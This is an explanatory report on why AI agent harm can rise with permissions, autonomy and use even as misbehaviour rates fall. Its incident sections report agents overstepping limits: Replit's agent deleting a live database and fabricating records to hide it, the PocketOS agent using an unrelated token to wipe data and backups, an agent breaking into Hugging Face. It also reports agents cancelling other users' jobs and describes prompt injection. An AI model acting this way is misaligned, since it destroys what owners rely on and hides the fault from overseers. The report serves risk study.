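# Rising consequence per action as AI systems gain permissions and autonomy

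## Why might AI risk rise even while AI systems misbehave less often?

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools, such as running code or sending payments, over many steps and with limited human review. The same model can power a chatbot and an agent, but the same mistake can do more harm when the model runs as an agent. Suppose a model wrongly concludes that a company's customer database is an unused copy. A chatbot can only show that conclusion to an engineer, who can check it, but an agent with access to the company's systems can delete the database.

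AI systems have caused harm both by giving false information and by acting directly. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, gives an example of each. Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline had to honor it. A coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions to freeze all changes, and fabricated about 4,000 records to cover the loss. The chatbot's error did damage only because a customer relied on it, whereas the coding agent destroyed the data itself. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis of how to interrupt agents, describes the shift from the first kind of harm to the second as a migration of risk from information to operations.

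How much an agent can do depends on its permissions and its autonomy. A permission is something the agent is technically able and allowed to do, such as deleting a database or moving funds. Autonomy is how much the agent does before a person reviews it. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) adapts a four-level scale of autonomy from the OECD. At the first level, the system only recommends. At the second, it proposes an action and waits for approval. At the third, it acts unless a person intervenes, and at the fourth, it acts with no human involvement. Permissions and autonomy can vary separately. One agent may have access to a bank account but need approval for every transfer, while another may run all night without review but only be able to read files. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats limits on permissions and limits on autonomy as distinct safeguards.

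Misbehavior means an action that the user or developer did not want and would have stopped. It may come from error, recklessness or a wrong goal. The definition covers all three because deleting a database harms its owner equally whatever the cause.

### Rate, exposure and severity

By some measures, newer models misbehave less. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid 2026. On simulated customer-service tasks, the newest models broke rules (verify the customer's identity, refund the correct amount) markedly less often than older ones. That is good news about one of the three quantities that determine total harm:

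- The **rate** is the share of an agent's actions that are misbehaviors.
- **Exposure** is the number of actions that agents take in a period.
- **Severity** is the harm done by one misbehavior, after people have undone whatever they can.

Multiplying them gives expected harm, the probability-weighted average of harm over the period:

expected harm = rate × exposure × average severity

Expected total harm equals the rate of misbehavior per action, times the number of actions, times the average harm per misbehavior. This is true by arithmetic, provided the averages describe the same set of actions. When the factors rise together, multiplying averages from separate studies understates the harm.

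Expected harm is the rate of misbehavior times exposure times severity, so it falls from one year to the next only if the rate falls by a larger factor than exposure times severity rises. An invented example shows how easily expected harm can rise even as the rate falls.

| | Year one | Year two | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 times lower |
| Exposure | 1 billion actions | 5 billion actions | 5 times higher |
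| Average severity | $10 | $40 | 4 times higher |
| Misbehaviors | 10,000 | 5,000 | halved |
| Expected harm | $100,000 | $200,000 | doubled |

The rate of misbehavior fell tenfold and the number of incidents halved, but exposure times severity rose twentyfold, so total harm doubled. To hold harm at $100,000, developers would have had to cut the rate to 1 in 2 million.

Harm per action, meanwhile, fell by 60 percent, from 0.01 cents to 0.004 cents. Total damage still doubled because agents did five times as much work in year two. Fewer incidents therefore did not mean less total harm, although the increase in harm may have been worth accepting, since the benefits may have grown by more than $100,000.

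Trout and colleagues give rough empirical estimates of the first two factors. From 2023 to 2025, their index of AI incidents roughly doubled each year, while their usage index grew about four and a half times each year. Over the two years, incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 percent, but the number of incidents still roughly quadrupled. If those indices are right, total harm fell only if the average incident became less than a quarter as harmful. The indices combine chatbots with agents and accidents with deliberate misuse, and Trout and colleagues consider the data too noisy and the period too short for strong conclusions.

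### From bank loans to agents

Banking regulators use a product of the same form. *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005), by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, sets out the formula for the average loss that a bank should expect on its loans:

expected loss = probability of default × loss given default × exposure at default

The probability of default is the chance that a borrower fails to repay within a year. Exposure at default is the amount the borrower owes at that point, and loss given default is the share of it that the bank never recovers. On a $200,000 loan with a 2 percent chance of default and a 40 percent loss given default, the bank should expect to lose $1,600.

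Nagaraj and Lee, two Federal Reserve economists writing in their own names, adapt banks' formula for expected credit loss to AI agents in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026). They define expected harm as the probability of a harmful action, times the severity if harm occurs, times the "blast radius". Severity is the size of the damage multiplied by the share that people fail to detect and repair in time. It corresponds to the money a bank never recovers, and the blast radius corresponds to exposure at default.

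"Exposure" has different meanings in the bank formula and the three-factor identity above. In the bank formula, it means the money at stake in one loan. Blast radius is similar because it also measures reach, meaning the records, accounts, systems or dollars that one action can affect. In the three-factor identity, exposure means the number of actions, and reach is part of severity. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful action per session and can reach 1,000 customer records, with $3 of lasting damage to each. The formula of Nagaraj and Lee gives an expected harm of 30 cents per session, or $300,000 over a million sessions. Doubling the records in reach would double that total by increasing severity, while doubling the sessions would double it by increasing exposure.

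The pricing method that Trout and colleagues propose comes closest to the identity, because insurers need the total. At its core, the method multiplies severity, probability and usage, and it measures usage directly, for example by counting the requests a customer's software sends to the model. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) gives an older, related formula, risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability, in which the multiplication signs mean only that the factors interact.

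Severity may not be expressible as a single number. Nagaraj and Lee argue that there is no defensible exchange rate between exposed customer records, dollars and regulatory breaches, and that using a fixed rate obscures a value judgment. This is a fair objection to any single dollar total, including the one in the table, but the identity still holds separately for each kind of harm, such as records exposed, hours of outage or money lost. A coarse scale creates a different problem. Rabanser and colleagues also compute risk as the probability of a violation times its expected severity, but they grade severity as 0.25, 0.5 or 1. Once a violation has the top grade, further damage cannot raise its score, so such a measure can track a falling violation rate far better than growing severity.

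### What autonomy adds

Many writers hold that risk grows with autonomy. The best-known statement of this view is *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, by Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) at Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models. They sorted AI systems into five levels of autonomy, from a model with no influence on what a program does next to one that writes and runs its own code, and examined how 14 values, including safety, privacy and accuracy, are affected as the level rises. Risk increased as users ceded more control, but they also found benefits, such as efficiency and assistance. They object only to the top level, and think semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance of risk and benefit.

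Mitchell and colleagues argue from cases and reasoning and did not measure harm at each level of autonomy. Some of their examples also depend more on permissions than on autonomy. They note that an agent with access to a bank account can drain it, and this could take a single step. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) makes a similar argument about autonomy. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 agent tools, links risk to both permissions and autonomy, saying it grows with an agent's autonomy, the complexity of its goals and the range of actions open to it. On the other side, Mitchell and colleagues cite advocates of highly autonomous AI who expect it to help with climate change and hunger. Low autonomy alone does not guarantee safety, since a malicious user can do harm with a system that only gives advice.

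One route from autonomy to risk is simple enough to calculate. Let h be the chance that any single step is a misbehavior, and let T be the number of steps in a session before a person looks. If steps are independent, the chance that all T are clean is (1 − h) multiplied by itself T times. The chance of at least one misbehavior is what remains:

1 − (1 − h)^T

If the chance of misbehavior at each step, h, is 1 in 1,000, a session of 10 steps has a 1 percent chance of containing a misbehavior. The chance is 9.5 percent at 100 steps, 18.1 percent at 200, and 63 percent at 1,000. Doubling the number of steps, T, slightly less than doubles the chance when h is small, because some of the added misbehaviors fall in sessions that already had one. Nagaraj and Lee, who use this formula, mistakenly write that doubling T raises the probability "super-linearly" in this case.

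Longer sessions can thus cancel out better behavior. If h falls tenfold, to 1 in 10,000, while sessions grow from 50 steps to 1,000, the chance of trouble in a session rises from 4.9 to 9.5 percent. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of tasks agents can complete unaided doubles about every four months, or grows eightfold a year. If unreviewed steps grow in proportion, h has to fall about eightfold a year to keep the risk per session constant.

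Session length should enter the identity only once. A hundred sessions of 10 steps and one session of 1,000 steps contain the same expected number of misbehaviors. The extra steps in a long session raise exposure if it counts actions, or the rate per session if it counts sessions. But the long session also removes the reviewer who might have stopped the agent after its first bad step.

The formula also assumes that h stays constant, but the evidence for this is unsettled. The assumption comes from research on how often agents fail at tasks, which is different from how often they misbehave. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant chance of failure per minute of human working time fitted test results well. At a constant rate, an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work would have a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. Ord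 later concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the rate instead falls as the agent proceeds. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, then proved that the usual data cannot establish such a decline. If every task has a constant hazard but some tasks are harder than others, the pooled results look exactly as if the hazard were falling.

In two safety tests, the risk of unsafe behavior did not grow with the number of turns as a constant chance per turn would predict. In *BLINDSPOT* (2026), which tests agents on long tasks, none of 16 unsafe runs went wrong in the first four turns, and only half had done so by turn 11. A constant chance would have put three or four of the failures in the first four turns. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) tested agents against an attacker that adapted to their responses. The share of unsafe episodes rose from 43.3 percent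 with a limit of four turns to 49.4 percent with a limit of ten, where a constant chance would have taken it to about 76 percent. The first result rests on only 16 unsafe runs, and the second comes from an adaptive attacker rather than ordinary use. More unreviewed steps give an agent more chances to go wrong, but assuming a constant chance per turn can overstate how fast the risk grows, especially when some situations cause an agent to fail immediately and others never do.

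### Growing severity and heavy-tailed severity

People often confuse two claims about the severity of AI misbehavior. One is that severity is growing, so the average misbehavior does more harm this year than last. The other is that severity is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme losses are common enough for a few events to cause most of the total harm within a single year.

Average severity and the heaviness of the tail can change independently. If every misbehavior costs exactly $10 in year one and exactly $40 in year two, severity has quadrupled but there is no tail. The Pareto distribution, the standard model of heavy tails, shows the reverse case. Above some minimum loss, the probability that a loss exceeds x is proportional to x^(−α), where α (alpha) is the tail exponent. A smaller α means a heavier tail. If α falls from 3 to 1.5 while the average loss stays at $10, the median loss drops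 from about $8.40 to $5.30, but the chance that a given loss exceeds $1,000 rises about 650-fold, from 3 in 10 million to 2 in 10,000.

Trout and colleagues nearly merge the two claims. Under the heading of "thickening tails", they trace the largest losses from the invented refund policy to lawsuits over tens of millions of dollars, then warn that losses could become heavy-tailed. A rising record loss is weak evidence for that. The record would also rise if every loss had grown by the same factor, which leaves α unchanged, or if there were more incidents with the same average and tail, because the largest of forty losses tends to exceed the largest of ten.

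The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision makes a similar distinction between expected loss and losses above it. Banks treat expected loss as a cost of doing business and cover it through prices and provisions. They hold capital against losses above that level, which are rare but sometimes very large. The three-factor identity gives only the expected loss, so it produces the same expected total of $100,000 for ten thousand losses of exactly $10 and for ten thousand draws from a heavy-tailed distribution with a mean of $10.

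## What makes one bad action by an AI agent more or less harmful?

How harmful a bad action is depends on how much it can affect (its reach), how badly it damages what it affects, and how much of that damage people can undo. An agent that deletes a million customer records instead of one makes the same mistake with greater reach. Publishing a medical history does more damage per record than garbling a phone number. A deletion that an engineer reverses in five minutes does little harm, even if it covered every record the company had.

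Nagaraj and Lee combine the damage and the chance of undoing it in one formula:

severity given harm = magnitude × (1 − probability of timely detection × probability of repair once detected)

Magnitude is the damage before anyone repairs it. The two probabilities multiplied together give the reversibility of the damage. Reach remains a separate multiplier.

Take two mistakes that each do $10,000 of damage. In the first, an agent deletes a file that staff would need $10,000 of working time to recreate, but the company keeps nightly backups for a month. In the second, an agent sends $10,000 to the wrong recipient through a payment system that does not allow reversals. With invented probabilities, the formula gives:

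| | Deleted file with a backup | Irrevocable payment |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Chance of timely detection | 95% | 95% |
| Chance of repair once detected | 98% | 0% |
| Share that nobody can undo | 6.9% | 100% |
| Severity | $690 | $10,000 |

The payment costs more than 14 times as much as the deletion. Perfect detection would cut the severity of the deletion to $200 but leave the payment at $10,000, because the payment can't be reversed. Only a control that acts before the money leaves the account can reduce that loss.

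The formula is most sensitive to the share of damage people can undo when that share is close to 100 percent. If it falls from 99 to 98 percent, severity doubles, even though reach and magnitude stay the same. A company's losses from agents could therefore double because it kept its backups for less time.

The formula treats repair as all or nothing and leaves out the harm people suffer while they wait for it. It also doesn't show how hard repair can be when someone else's agent causes the harm. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) points out that the victim sees the agent's traffic or messages but not the account behind them, while the company that hosts the model has the account records but does not see the harm. When an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face in 2026 during a security evaluation, Hugging Face contained the attack but identified its source only once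 its investigation connected with OpenAI's.

### Money

The cost of a payment error depends far more on how much money the agent can access than on how minor the mistake is. An agent that misses the decimal point in an invoice for $1,250.00 reads it as $125,000 and overpays by $123,750. If the account holds only $2,000, the same mistake makes the payment fail. Automated software can also cause a large loss by repeating a small error thousands of times before anyone checks.

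Knight Capital, an American brokerage, lost more than $460 million by the second route on August 1, 2012. Its order router was conventional software, not an AI model, but like an agent it acted directly on the market without waiting for a person. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the router received 212 small orders from retail customers and kept trading after it had filled them. In 45 minutes it made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 19,000 for each customer order. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

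The error left Knight with about $6.65 billion in stock positions. Knight could trade its way out of them, so its lasting loss was about 7 percent of their value. That still averaged $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes.

Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff saw the positions growing but did not stop the orders in time to prevent most of the loss. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. The SEC concluded that the speed of automated trading can turn "an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

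### Code deployment

When a company deploys a code change, it copies the change to every machine that runs the program, so any fault in it reaches every user. The program may execute a mistake millions of times, even though the person or agent who wrote the change made it only once. For this reason, companies often release a change to a few machines first, so that a fault that shows up there affects only a small share of users.

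Knight's loss began with a faulty deployment. According to the SEC, a technician copied new code to seven of the router's eight servers in late July 2012 and missed the eighth. That server still held an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the part of Power Peg that counted filled shares, so the function could no longer detect when an order was complete, and Knight did not retest it. The new code reused an order marker that had once switched Power Peg on. When orders with that marker arrived on August 1, seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg and kept trading after the orders were filled.

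Knight had released the code in stages over several days, but this did not expose the fault because the orders that triggered it came only when a new trading program opened on August 1. A second technician might have spotted the missing copy, but Knight did not require a second check.

Deployments can be harder to reverse than they look. An engineer can often reinstall the previous version of a program within minutes, but doing so does not undo the trades the faulty version has made, the emails it has sent or the data it has deleted. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how agents fail, lists code deployment among the uses where failure has "significant but recoverable" consequences. Knight's experience suggests that the effects of running faulty code are often not recoverable, even when the code itself is.

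### Infrastructure

Infrastructure here means the servers, databases and storage that other programs depend on. Cloud providers let customers manage these with short commands, so an agent can delete all of a company's records as easily as it can delete a test file.

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage their bookings. Live Science reported in *'I violated every principle I was given'* that the agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The deletion took nine seconds and a single call to the cloud provider, Railway. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS founder Jer Crane, customers arrived to collect cars the next morning, a Saturday, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms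 rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

At first the loss looked permanent. Railway stored the backups in the same volume (a virtual disk) as the data, so one command deleted both. Information Age reported in *Gone in 9 seconds* that the newest backup PocketOS could recover was three months old. Reversibility therefore depends partly on reach, because an agent that can reach the backups can destroy both the data and the means of restoring it in a single action.

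Within days, however, Railway restored the data and broadened its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours, according to *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* in Tom's Hardware. The recovery reduced the severity of the agent's action from three months of lost bookings to several days of disruption, although the action itself was the same. Severity depended heavily on what the storage provider could do afterward, which neither the agent nor its owner knew at the time. The recovery could not undo the disruption to the rental firms that Saturday, a kind of harm the formula leaves out.

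An unsupervised agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped the finished season of a TV show weeks before its release, erasing months of work, according to Tom's Hardware in *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*.

Replit's agent fabricated records to cover its 2025 deletion, and this kind of fabrication can increase the harm by delaying detection, because a database full of plausible entries looks healthier than an empty one. Delay matters because some repairs are possible only for a limited time. If a provider erases a backup after 48 hours, staff who notice a deletion on the first day lose little data, but by the third day they may have lost all of it.

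### Other agents

An agent that directs other agents has the combined reach of all of them. If it passes a wrong assumption to eight agents, each may treat the assumption as fact and return faulty work. Nagaraj and Lee add that agents address each other in ordinary language, so a compromised agent may persuade another to act even if their systems have no technical link. A team can also miss checks that a single agent would have made, because each member attends to its own part of the job. Social psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from 1960s studies in which bystanders were slower to help in an emergency when others were present.

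*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) tested whether AI agents show the same pattern. The researchers gave a job either to one agent or to a team of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight coders. All nine agents ran on the same model. The researchers ran the experiment with five of Anthropic's Claude models, typically about 30 times for each model and arrangement.

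In one job, the agents had to build a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and missing a case was fatal. The instructions asked the agents to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less per patient. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and catching 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the 95 percent target, cost at least $1,445 per patient. The agents had to decide how much safety to give up to save money, and the teams gave up far more safety.

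With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. It missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 cases. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6, and 5 points or less for the other two models.

To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Testing and noticing correspond to the probability of detection in the severity formula, and fixing corresponds to the probability of repair. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on safety. Adjusting for testing reduced the difference to 18 points, adding noticing the harm reduced it to 17, and adding attempts at a fix reduced it to 4. So the teams'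 main weakness was in responding to the faults they found, which agents often ignored, explained away or left to someone else. The model reading the transcripts knew how each run had ended, which may have biased its judgments, although it had to support each one with a quotation.

The results were less clear on other jobs. When Srinivasan and colleagues asked for a news recommender that had to trade page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. Testing, discovery and fixing consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. On ten consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients, the gap was clear for Claude Opus 4.1 and smaller for most other models.

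Having agents review each other's work or giving them a group chat did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, who was a coder responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. On the sepsis job, this combination brought teams back to the level of a single agent.

The agents in those experiments shared a goal. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that work for different people and draw on the same limited resource. They ran 77 scenarios in four settings, with up to five models from three developers, and compared a team that had one agent per user with a single coordinator that served everyone. These are the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the settings, with agents that could message each other:

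| Shared resource | Measure of success | One coordinator | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for adding code before a release | Value of code added, as a share of the best feasible plan | 92% | 81% |
| Fully booked clinic | Urgent patients seen in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

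In the fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips, and one user had a special request. The coordinator honored it about twice as often as the teams did. The request was sent to the agent that placed the order in 94 to 99 percent of completed runs, but it entered that agent's working text before the order went through in only 47 to 67 percent. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 cases and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73 percent succeeded, compared with 46 percent when they reran them without the block.

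Agents in larger teams also left more to others. In the computing-budget setting, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen. OpenAI's GPT models and the Chinese model Qwen had the opposite problem, cancelling or cutting back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Opus 5 never did this. Runs with such interference usually produced more total value than runs without it, so a measure of the group's success can hide losses to individual users.

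Paliskara and colleagues mostly measured work left undone rather than damage. Their results bear on severity mainly because an agent that shares a resource can reach other people's work, and because everyone in a leaderless team may see a problem without anyone taking charge of it. This weakness is not inherent in having many agents, since three plain instructions about booking urgent patients raised the Opus 5 team's success in the clinic from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, well above the coordinator's rate.

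### How permissions combine

A permission that is harmless by itself can become dangerous in combination with another. An agent that can only read confidential files, or only email people outside the company, cannot leak the files, but an agent that can do both can send them to a stranger in one message. Ten permissions form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, so a manager who approves permissions one at a time can easily miss a harmful combination.

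The deletion at PocketOS came from a combination of permissions that nobody had intended. Crane says the agent was doing routine work in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a problem with its login credentials. It searched for another credential and found an access token in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway did not limit its tokens to particular operations, so this one could also delete live data. Permission to read project files and a token for managing domains each seemed harmless, but together with the ability to run commands, they let the agent erase the company's database. It did so after guessing that the deletion would affect only the staging copy.

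Permissions that an agent never uses also add to the harm it could do. An agent may need only 1,000 customer records for its daily work but have access to a million. Counting only the 1,000 understates what an attacker who takes control of the agent could reach. Banks face a similar problem with credit lines, because a customer who has borrowed $20,000 of a $100,000 limit may borrow much of the rest before defaulting. If a bank expects such customers to draw half of the unused $80,000, it counts its exposure as $60,000. Nagaraj and Lee propose a "capability conversion factor" that would count a share of an agent's unused permissions in the same way. They argue that the factor is highest under attack, when the intruder looks for unused tools and ways to gain further access, but they do not estimate it from data.

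Agents are vulnerable to this kind of takeover because, as Syed and colleagues explain, language models do not reliably separate their instructions from other text they read. An attacker can hide a command in a web page or an email, a technique called prompt injection. An agent with permission to send money may then send it for the attacker, even if it has never used that permission before.

Accidents can also activate unused capabilities. Knight's old Power Peg function had been idle for nine years when a reused marker switched it on. Deleting it from all eight servers, as Knight had planned, would have removed the danger.

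### The model's own skill

An agent running on a more capable model can do more damage with the same permissions, because it can find and use more of what those permissions technically allow. At PocketOS, the agent had to find a token, work out what it gave access to, and write a valid deletion command. A weaker model might have stopped at the login problem.

Computer security is the clearest example. Trout and colleagues note that Mythos Preview can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help. Permission to run programs on one connected machine gave most earlier models access to little more than that machine. The same permission may give a model that can break into other machines access to a whole network, as the 2026 break-ins during cybersecurity tests showed.

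Skill can also lower severity. A better model may notice its own mistake sooner, or know how to restore what it deleted. The available evidence does not settle whether skill raises or lowers severity overall. Trout and colleagues say that the most serious incidents appear to be getting worse because capability is improving faster than reliability. Their evidence comes from incidents in different years and products, where permissions, users and the number of agents changed along with the models. The experiment by Srinivasan and colleagues is a cleaner comparison, since all five models had the same tools. More capable models had larger safety gaps between teams and single agents on the sepsis job, but the most capable one had the smallest gap on the news recommender. However, the experiment measured how well safe behavior carries over to teams, not how much damage each misbehavior does.

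Autonomy plausibly makes an agent's failures more severe, because the less often a person reviews its work, the less likely anyone is to catch a failure in time. But many published claims about this are design judgments rather than measurements. Syed and colleagues, for example, rate the severity of a dozen kinds of agent failure and say that they assigned the ratings themselves. One of their four criteria is how autonomous the agent was when it failed, so the ratings are not evidence that autonomy makes failures worse.

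*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that help run computer networks and cloud services. It likewise ranks agents by autonomy and recommends stricter controls at each level, though Bilal and colleagues label these controls as their own synthesis. They also reviewed 185 works to see whether evidence of safety keeps pace with agents' authority. That evidence was comparatively strong for agents that only read data and diagnose faults, but much less complete for agents that change a live system themselves, where a mistake can do the most damage.

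## Are agents being given more powerful permissions and less checking?

A growing share of the tools people install for agents can change things rather than only read them, and people individually approve fewer of an agent's steps. Both trends are clearest in software development. It is harder to say whether a growing share of agents' actions are irreversible, because the largest study of that question covers only one period.

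### Risky and irreversible actions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on two sources. The first is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through Anthropic's public API, the interface that lets developers build its Claude models into their own software. A tool call is a single action, such as editing a file or sending an email. The second is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where the researchers could follow whole sessions.

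The researchers could not read customers' data for privacy reasons, so they had Claude score each tool call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. They then grouped similar actions and averaged the scores. A risk of 1 means a mistake would have no consequences, and a risk of 10 means the action could cause substantial harm. An agent scores low on autonomy if it seems to follow explicit instructions and high if it seems to operate independently.

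The risk scores are rough. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4, twice the 2.2 for trading cryptocurrency autonomously, although a bad trade can lose money permanently. Anthropic could not tell whether those trades were real or simulated. It also suspects that many of the riskiest groups of actions, such as one in which agents planted code to steal access keys, were security tests.

Most actions scored low for risk. Claude classified 80 percent of actions as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. It classified 73 percent as involving a person in some way and 0.8 percent as irreversible.

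The figure for human involvement is probably too high. In Anthropic's manual checks, Claude was nearly always right when it labeled an action as having no human involved, but it sometimes labeled an action as having human involvement when there was none. For example, a customer's message can look like supervision when the agent is only sorting it. Some customers may review their agents' work later, though, where Anthropic can't see it. Involvement fell as tasks got harder, from 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, to 67 percent on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

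If 0.8 percent of actions are irreversible, a billion actions include 8 million that can't be undone. Most of these may be harmless. For example, a company can't take back an email to a customer, but it usually wanted the agent to send it. If, to invent a figure, one in 10,000 of these irreversible actions were a misbehavior, a billion actions would include 800 irreversible misbehaviors. Reversibility is also hard to judge from a single tool call, as the recovery at PocketOS showed.

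The 0.8 percent is a share of actions, so it mostly reflects agents that take many small steps, such as repeated file edits. The share of whole tasks that include an irreversible step is likely to be higher. If irreversible actions were spread evenly and independently, about a third of 50-step tasks would contain at least one. The sample covers one company's customers in late 2025 and early 2026, so it cannot show whether the share of irreversible actions is rising.

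### Tools that act

The best evidence of a trend comes from *How are AI agents used?*, in which Merlin Stein of the UK AI Security Institute tracked public tools built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Developers publish these tools in small programs called MCP servers, each of which offers one or more tools. Stein used an AI model to sort 177,436 tools into those that read data, those that analyze it and those that act, for example by editing files or sending emails. Downloads shifted strongly toward tools that act:

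| Share of monthly tool downloads | November 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that act | 27% | 65% |
| Tools that act, from registered companies only | 21% | 71% |
| General-purpose tools | 41% | 50% |

General-purpose tools, which let an agent control a web browser or run any code it writes, drove most of the shift, and 94 percent of downloads of general-purpose servers were for servers that let an agent act. Such tools make permissions harder to limit. A manager who approves a tool for transferring cryptocurrency knows what it does, but an agent with a browser can do almost anything its user could do on the web.

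The number of servers that let agents make payments rose about 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, when they made up about 8 percent of the servers in the study. The total number of public tools rose about 36-fold over the same period, so payments probably did not become a larger share of what agents could do. This comparison is rough because one figure counts servers and the other counts tools.

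Not every tool that acts can do great damage. Stein estimated the stakes by matching tools to occupations and using a US government survey in which workers report how much their decisions affect other people and their employer. Most of the tools that act supported medium-stakes occupations, such as systems administration. Finance was the main exception, with more tools that act than expected from the general pattern. In other high-stakes occupations, tools typically handled the less consequential parts of the job. For example, medical tools processed images but did not authorize prescriptions.

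Downloads are also a better measure of what agents could do than of what they did. Stein had download figures for 3,854 of the 19,388 servers and counted each installation as one use of every tool on the server. If an agent installs a server only to read files, but the server can also edit files, the installation still adds to the share of tools that act. The figures also exclude private tools inside companies. Human reviewers agreed with the model's sorting 81 percent of the time, so some tools are in the wrong category. These errors would explain the trend only if they had changed a great deal over 16 months.

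A later and larger count, *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026), found 1,328,233 tools on 124,267 servers across 17 marketplaces. About 85 percent of them served purposes other than software development, compared with about a third in Stein's data. The two studies used different sources and categories, so the gap doesn't show that agents moved into new fields within a few months. Available tools may also go unused. Software and IT tools made up 67 percent of the tools in Stein's data, but the servers that mainly hosted them accounted for 90 percent of server downloads.

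Data on actual use show a smaller change in the same direction as the downloads. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. The share of sessions spent mainly on operating software, such as deploying it, configuring it and running automated data pipelines, rose from 14 to 21 percent. The share spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 percent. Because a faulty deployment can reach every user, this shift plausibly raises the harm one mistake can do. But the operating category also includes monitoring, which may not change anything. A model also categorized the sessions by reading transcripts, and it may have misclassified some.

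### Approval and review

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) explains that users of Claude's apps can set each kind of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". For example, they might let an agent read their calendar freely but make it ask before it sends an invitation. Anthropic expects agents to pose greater risks as businesses trust them with more consequential actions.

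Experienced users more often let agents run without any manual approval. In its February study, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions did this in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent among people with 750 sessions. Some of this gap may exist because people who keep using the product that long differ from those who don't.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. (A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving steps in advance to watching the agent and stepping in. Watching works well for mistakes that unfold slowly or that people can undo, but it offers little protection against a single destructive command like the one at PocketOS.

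The longest turns grew as well. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat from mid-January as the number of users doubled. The median stayed at around 45 seconds, so only a small group of heavy users left Claude Code alone for longer. OpenAI's *how agents are transforming work* measures task size instead. By May 2026, about a quarter of sampled individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had given it at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours.

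By June 2026, many users had switched approvals off, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. Among active users of the command-line version, 49.5 percent had written a standing rule that let some commands run without asking, a share that was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Five percent allowed any command outright, and another 43 percent had rules that allowed nearly as much. For example, a rule that lets an agent run any Python program also lets it delete files or send data to a stranger.

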